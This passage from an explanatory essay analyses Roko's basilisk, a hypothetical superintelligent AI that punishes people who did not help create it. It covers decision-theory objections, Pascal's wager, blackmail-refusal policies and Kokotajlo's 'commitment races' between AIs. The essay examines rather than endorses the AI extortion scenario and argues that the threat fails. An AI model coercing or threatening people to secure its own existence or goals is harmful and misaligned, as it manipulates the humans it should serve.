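More recent posts on LessWrong argue that the forum has dismissed the threat without a conclusive reason. One user, who was plainly frightened by the idea, asked for a single clear argument against it and later explained why none of the answers had been enough. In this user's version, the AI wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can and is not benevolent, so the objection that a kind AI would not torture anybody does not apply.

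The user says Alice only has to follow the short argument for punishment. If that argument is sound, the AI will find it too. She doesn't need a detailed model of the AI, because most of what goes on in a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes her.

The argument is sound only if punishing people benefits the AI, which requires that they would have behaved differently towards an AI that didn't punish. Alice can't establish this by following the argument, because she would find it just as convincing if the AI were going to spare her. A superintelligence could notice that and decide not to punish her. The user concedes part of this, accepting that if the AI can reject the argument, any human who found it sound was mistaken.

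Other users were more confident. One recalled an earlier discussion in which somebody asked whether an AI could really make the chance that punishment was worthwhile smaller than one in a trillion trillion, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reportedly answered with an unqualified yes. Such an extreme figure seems hard to justify for an agent that nobody has met, though the argument about bluffing doesn't depend on it.

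The frightened user can also answer the objection that punishing leaves the AI worse off: the AI could punish people in only a small, randomly chosen share of possible worlds. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, he needs to punish only slightly more than 20% of refusals to make helping worthwhile for her. He would then lose about 1 per refusal on average instead of 5, and with a harsher penalty he could punish even less often. But this also makes bluffing harder to detect, because Alice can't distinguish a Bob who punishes one refusal in five from one who never punishes.

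The user and a commenter also discussed what sort of AI would reason like this. The commenter argued that an AI that began as a causal agent would change itself only to influence predictions not yet made, as "Son of CDT" does. The user replied that it might learn a logical decision theory before it became superintelligent. The commenter answered that learning about a theory is different from adopting it, which seems right, since most decision theorists know several theories that they reject.

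The threat requires every premise to hold, so people can disagree about which is weakest and all be right that the threat fails. Their disagreement about which objection is decisive therefore doesn't support the user's conclusion that the question is still open and that someone who is already deeply worried should give in. Suppose a reader thinks that each of the five premises has a one in five chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125.

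### Enormous penalties and rival threats

A chance of one in 3,125 may not reassure somebody who thinks the punishment could last for thousands of years. If *L* is 1,000,000 and *c* is still 10, the condition holds whenever *q* × *r* is greater than one in 100,000. Whatever probability Alice chooses, somebody can imagine a penalty large enough to meet the condition.

Blaise Pascal similarly argued that people should try to believe in God, because they give up little by believing and might otherwise lose an eternity of happiness. The anthropologist Beth Singler makes this comparison in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* and treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, meaning a commitment that takes a religious form without belonging to any official faith.

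The traditional reply to Pascal is that there could also be a god who punishes believers. Likewise, a rival AI might punish people for having helped Bob. Let *p* be the chance that Bob will exist and punish Alice if she refuses, and *s* the chance that a rival will exist and punish her if she helps. If both penalties are *L*, she should help only when

(*p* − *s*) × *L* > *c*

When the penalty is 50, a rival can easily change her decision, just as the risk of sharing a clean-up bill changed the factory owner's.

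When the penalty is 1,000,000, the rival has to cancel the threat almost exactly. If *p* and *s* are both 0.001, she should refuse. But if *p* is 0.00102 and *s* is still 0.001, helping lowers her expected penalty by 20, which is more than the 10 she gives up by helping.

The frightened user thinks the basilisk is more credible than the alternative gods raised against Pascal's wager, because those gods are mere inventions, whereas many people expect somebody to build a superintelligent AI. The user also thinks an AI is more likely to adopt the original threat than its reverse, because so many people have heard of the original.

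In reply, another user pointed out that what is famous among humans has little influence on which AI comes to exist or what it wants. Rivals could include AIs with competing goals, AIs that care about human welfare, and AIs that punish anyone who gives in to extortion. It is also unclear which actions would help one of these AIs but not another. To act on the threat, Alice would have to trust her estimate of *p* − *s* to five decimal places, even though she can't be sure whether the difference is positive or negative. If she has no good reason to think it is either, helping leaves her 10 worse off.

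That reply works because every threat in the example is imaginary. If a government has published a law and fined people under it, the factory owner has much better evidence about which penalty to expect, and she can't cancel that evidence by imagining another government with the opposite law.

### Refusing to give in

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also said that an obvious way out was to accept every trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. A blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who he knows will ignore threats.

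Yudkowsky and Soares later illustrated this with a problem called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Starting it also sends the victim a letter.

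Causal and evidential theorists who receive the letter pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A functional decision theorist refuses. Unlike the machine in Retro Blackmail, she cannot rewrite herself beforehand, so she chooses after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, everyone who would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, and no one who would refuse gets it.

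Refusing can still be the better policy if the blackmailer's predictions are occasionally wrong. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusers then lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average, while people who pay lose about $1,000. If the chance of error were 0.002, refusers would lose $2,000 on average, and paying would be better. When the demand is this small compared with the damage, refusing makes sense only against an extremely accurate blackmailer.

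The blackmailer loses 1,000 times as much from a refusal as she gains from a payment, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the victim will pay. Bob needs much less certainty, since threatening Alice is worthwhile for him if the chance that she will give in is above 1 in 21.

So Bob has to know that Alice would refuse, and it isn't obvious how he could. He finds out later that she didn't help, but people fail to help for many reasons, such as never hearing of the threat or not believing it. If he can tell that Alice would have refused whatever he did, he knows that threatening her could never have gained him anything. If he can't tell, her safety may depend on what everyone else does.

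Suppose he has to adopt one policy for 100 people who can all predict it accurately. If 90 of them always refuse and ten give in to a real threat, punishing refusals brings him 10 × 100 − 90 × 5 = 550. If 96 refuse and four give in, he loses 80. A minority of refusers would therefore not be safe, but nearly universal refusal would make the policy unprofitable. He gets the 550 only if the ten who give in can tell a real threat from a bluff.

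Alice's position is easier than the blackmail victim's in one respect, because nobody has sent her a letter. Schwarz's complaint that it would be insane to accept ruin when you could avoid it for $1 applies to someone whose blackmailer has already acted. Alice has only imagined that somebody might one day threaten her, so by ignoring the idea she doesn't give up a known way to escape a known danger.

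An agent that refuses threats also needs a way to tell them from acceptable offers. It could compare each outcome with what would have happened if the other agent had been unable to affect it. In the reward version, Alice gains 10 compared with having nothing to do with Bob. In the punishment version, she loses 10 by giving in and 50 by refusing. This comparison would allow Bob's promise and rule out his threat, as Gauthier's test does.

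But the factory owner is also worse off than she would be if no government could fine her, and few people would say that a law against pollution is blackmail. To distinguish such a law from blackmail, we would need to say what she was entitled to do in the first place. Nobody has produced a formal definition of blackmail that does this, or proved whether updateless agents would settle on refusing blackmail or giving in to it.

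### Racing to commit first

If Alice can protect herself by committing to refuse, Bob can try to commit to punishing her before she does. Suppose each of them adopts a policy and both policies are accurate predictions of what they will do:

| Alice's policy | Bob's policy | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives in to threats | punishes refusals | −10 | 100 |
| gives in to threats | never punishes | 0 | 0 |
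| refuses threats | punishes refusals | −50 | −5 |
| refuses threats | never punishes | 0 | 0 |

If Alice is certain to refuse, Bob does best by never punishing, but if Bob is certain to punish, Alice does best by giving in. Each therefore wants to commit to a policy first and leave the other to adapt.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can lead to disaster. His argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions. They do not care, for example, whether they face their options because somebody has treated them maliciously. He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They will happily threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they adapt to whatever incentives other agents set for them.

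An agent like this has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. If it waits, it may find that its opponent has already committed and have to give way. But if both hurry, each may commit without knowing that the other has, and they end up with −50 and −5.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, sees the same danger. Credible commitments could help AIs cooperate, as they do for two copies of CliqueBot, but they could also let several AIs lock in demands that can't all be met.

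Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get into such a race. In his example, two people can share $10 but get nothing if they fail to agree, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6 and claims to be committed to it, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. If that probability is 80%, for instance, the other person gets 0.8 × $6, or $4.80, on average, no matter how early they made the commitment. That is less than the $5 they could have had by asking for a fair share.

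Alice could treat Bob the same way. She doesn't think he is entitled to gain anything by threatening her, so she can give in with any probability below 1 in 21, which is low enough to make the threat unprofitable.

Kokotajlo replied that an agent who reasons like this is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and that he was less sure than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution, even in theory. An AI might also get caught in a race before it was sophisticated enough to avoid one. Yudkowsky's method also runs into difficulty when people disagree about fairness. If one person sincerely believes that $6 is a fair share and the other believes that it is $5, they will fail to agree more than one time in six, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

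One proposal for avoiding some of these clashes is a compulsory waiting period. Agents would announce their commitments but wouldn't be bound by them until the period ended. Each could then confirm or withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others had decided. This might work for two AIs that exist at the same time and accept the rule. But Alice can't wait to see whether Bob confirms his threat, because she has to decide before he exists.

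Alice may not need such a rule, though, because Bob can win a race only against somebody who can tell that he has committed. If he binds himself to punish Alice and she can't detect it, he has only bound himself to lose 5 whenever she refuses.
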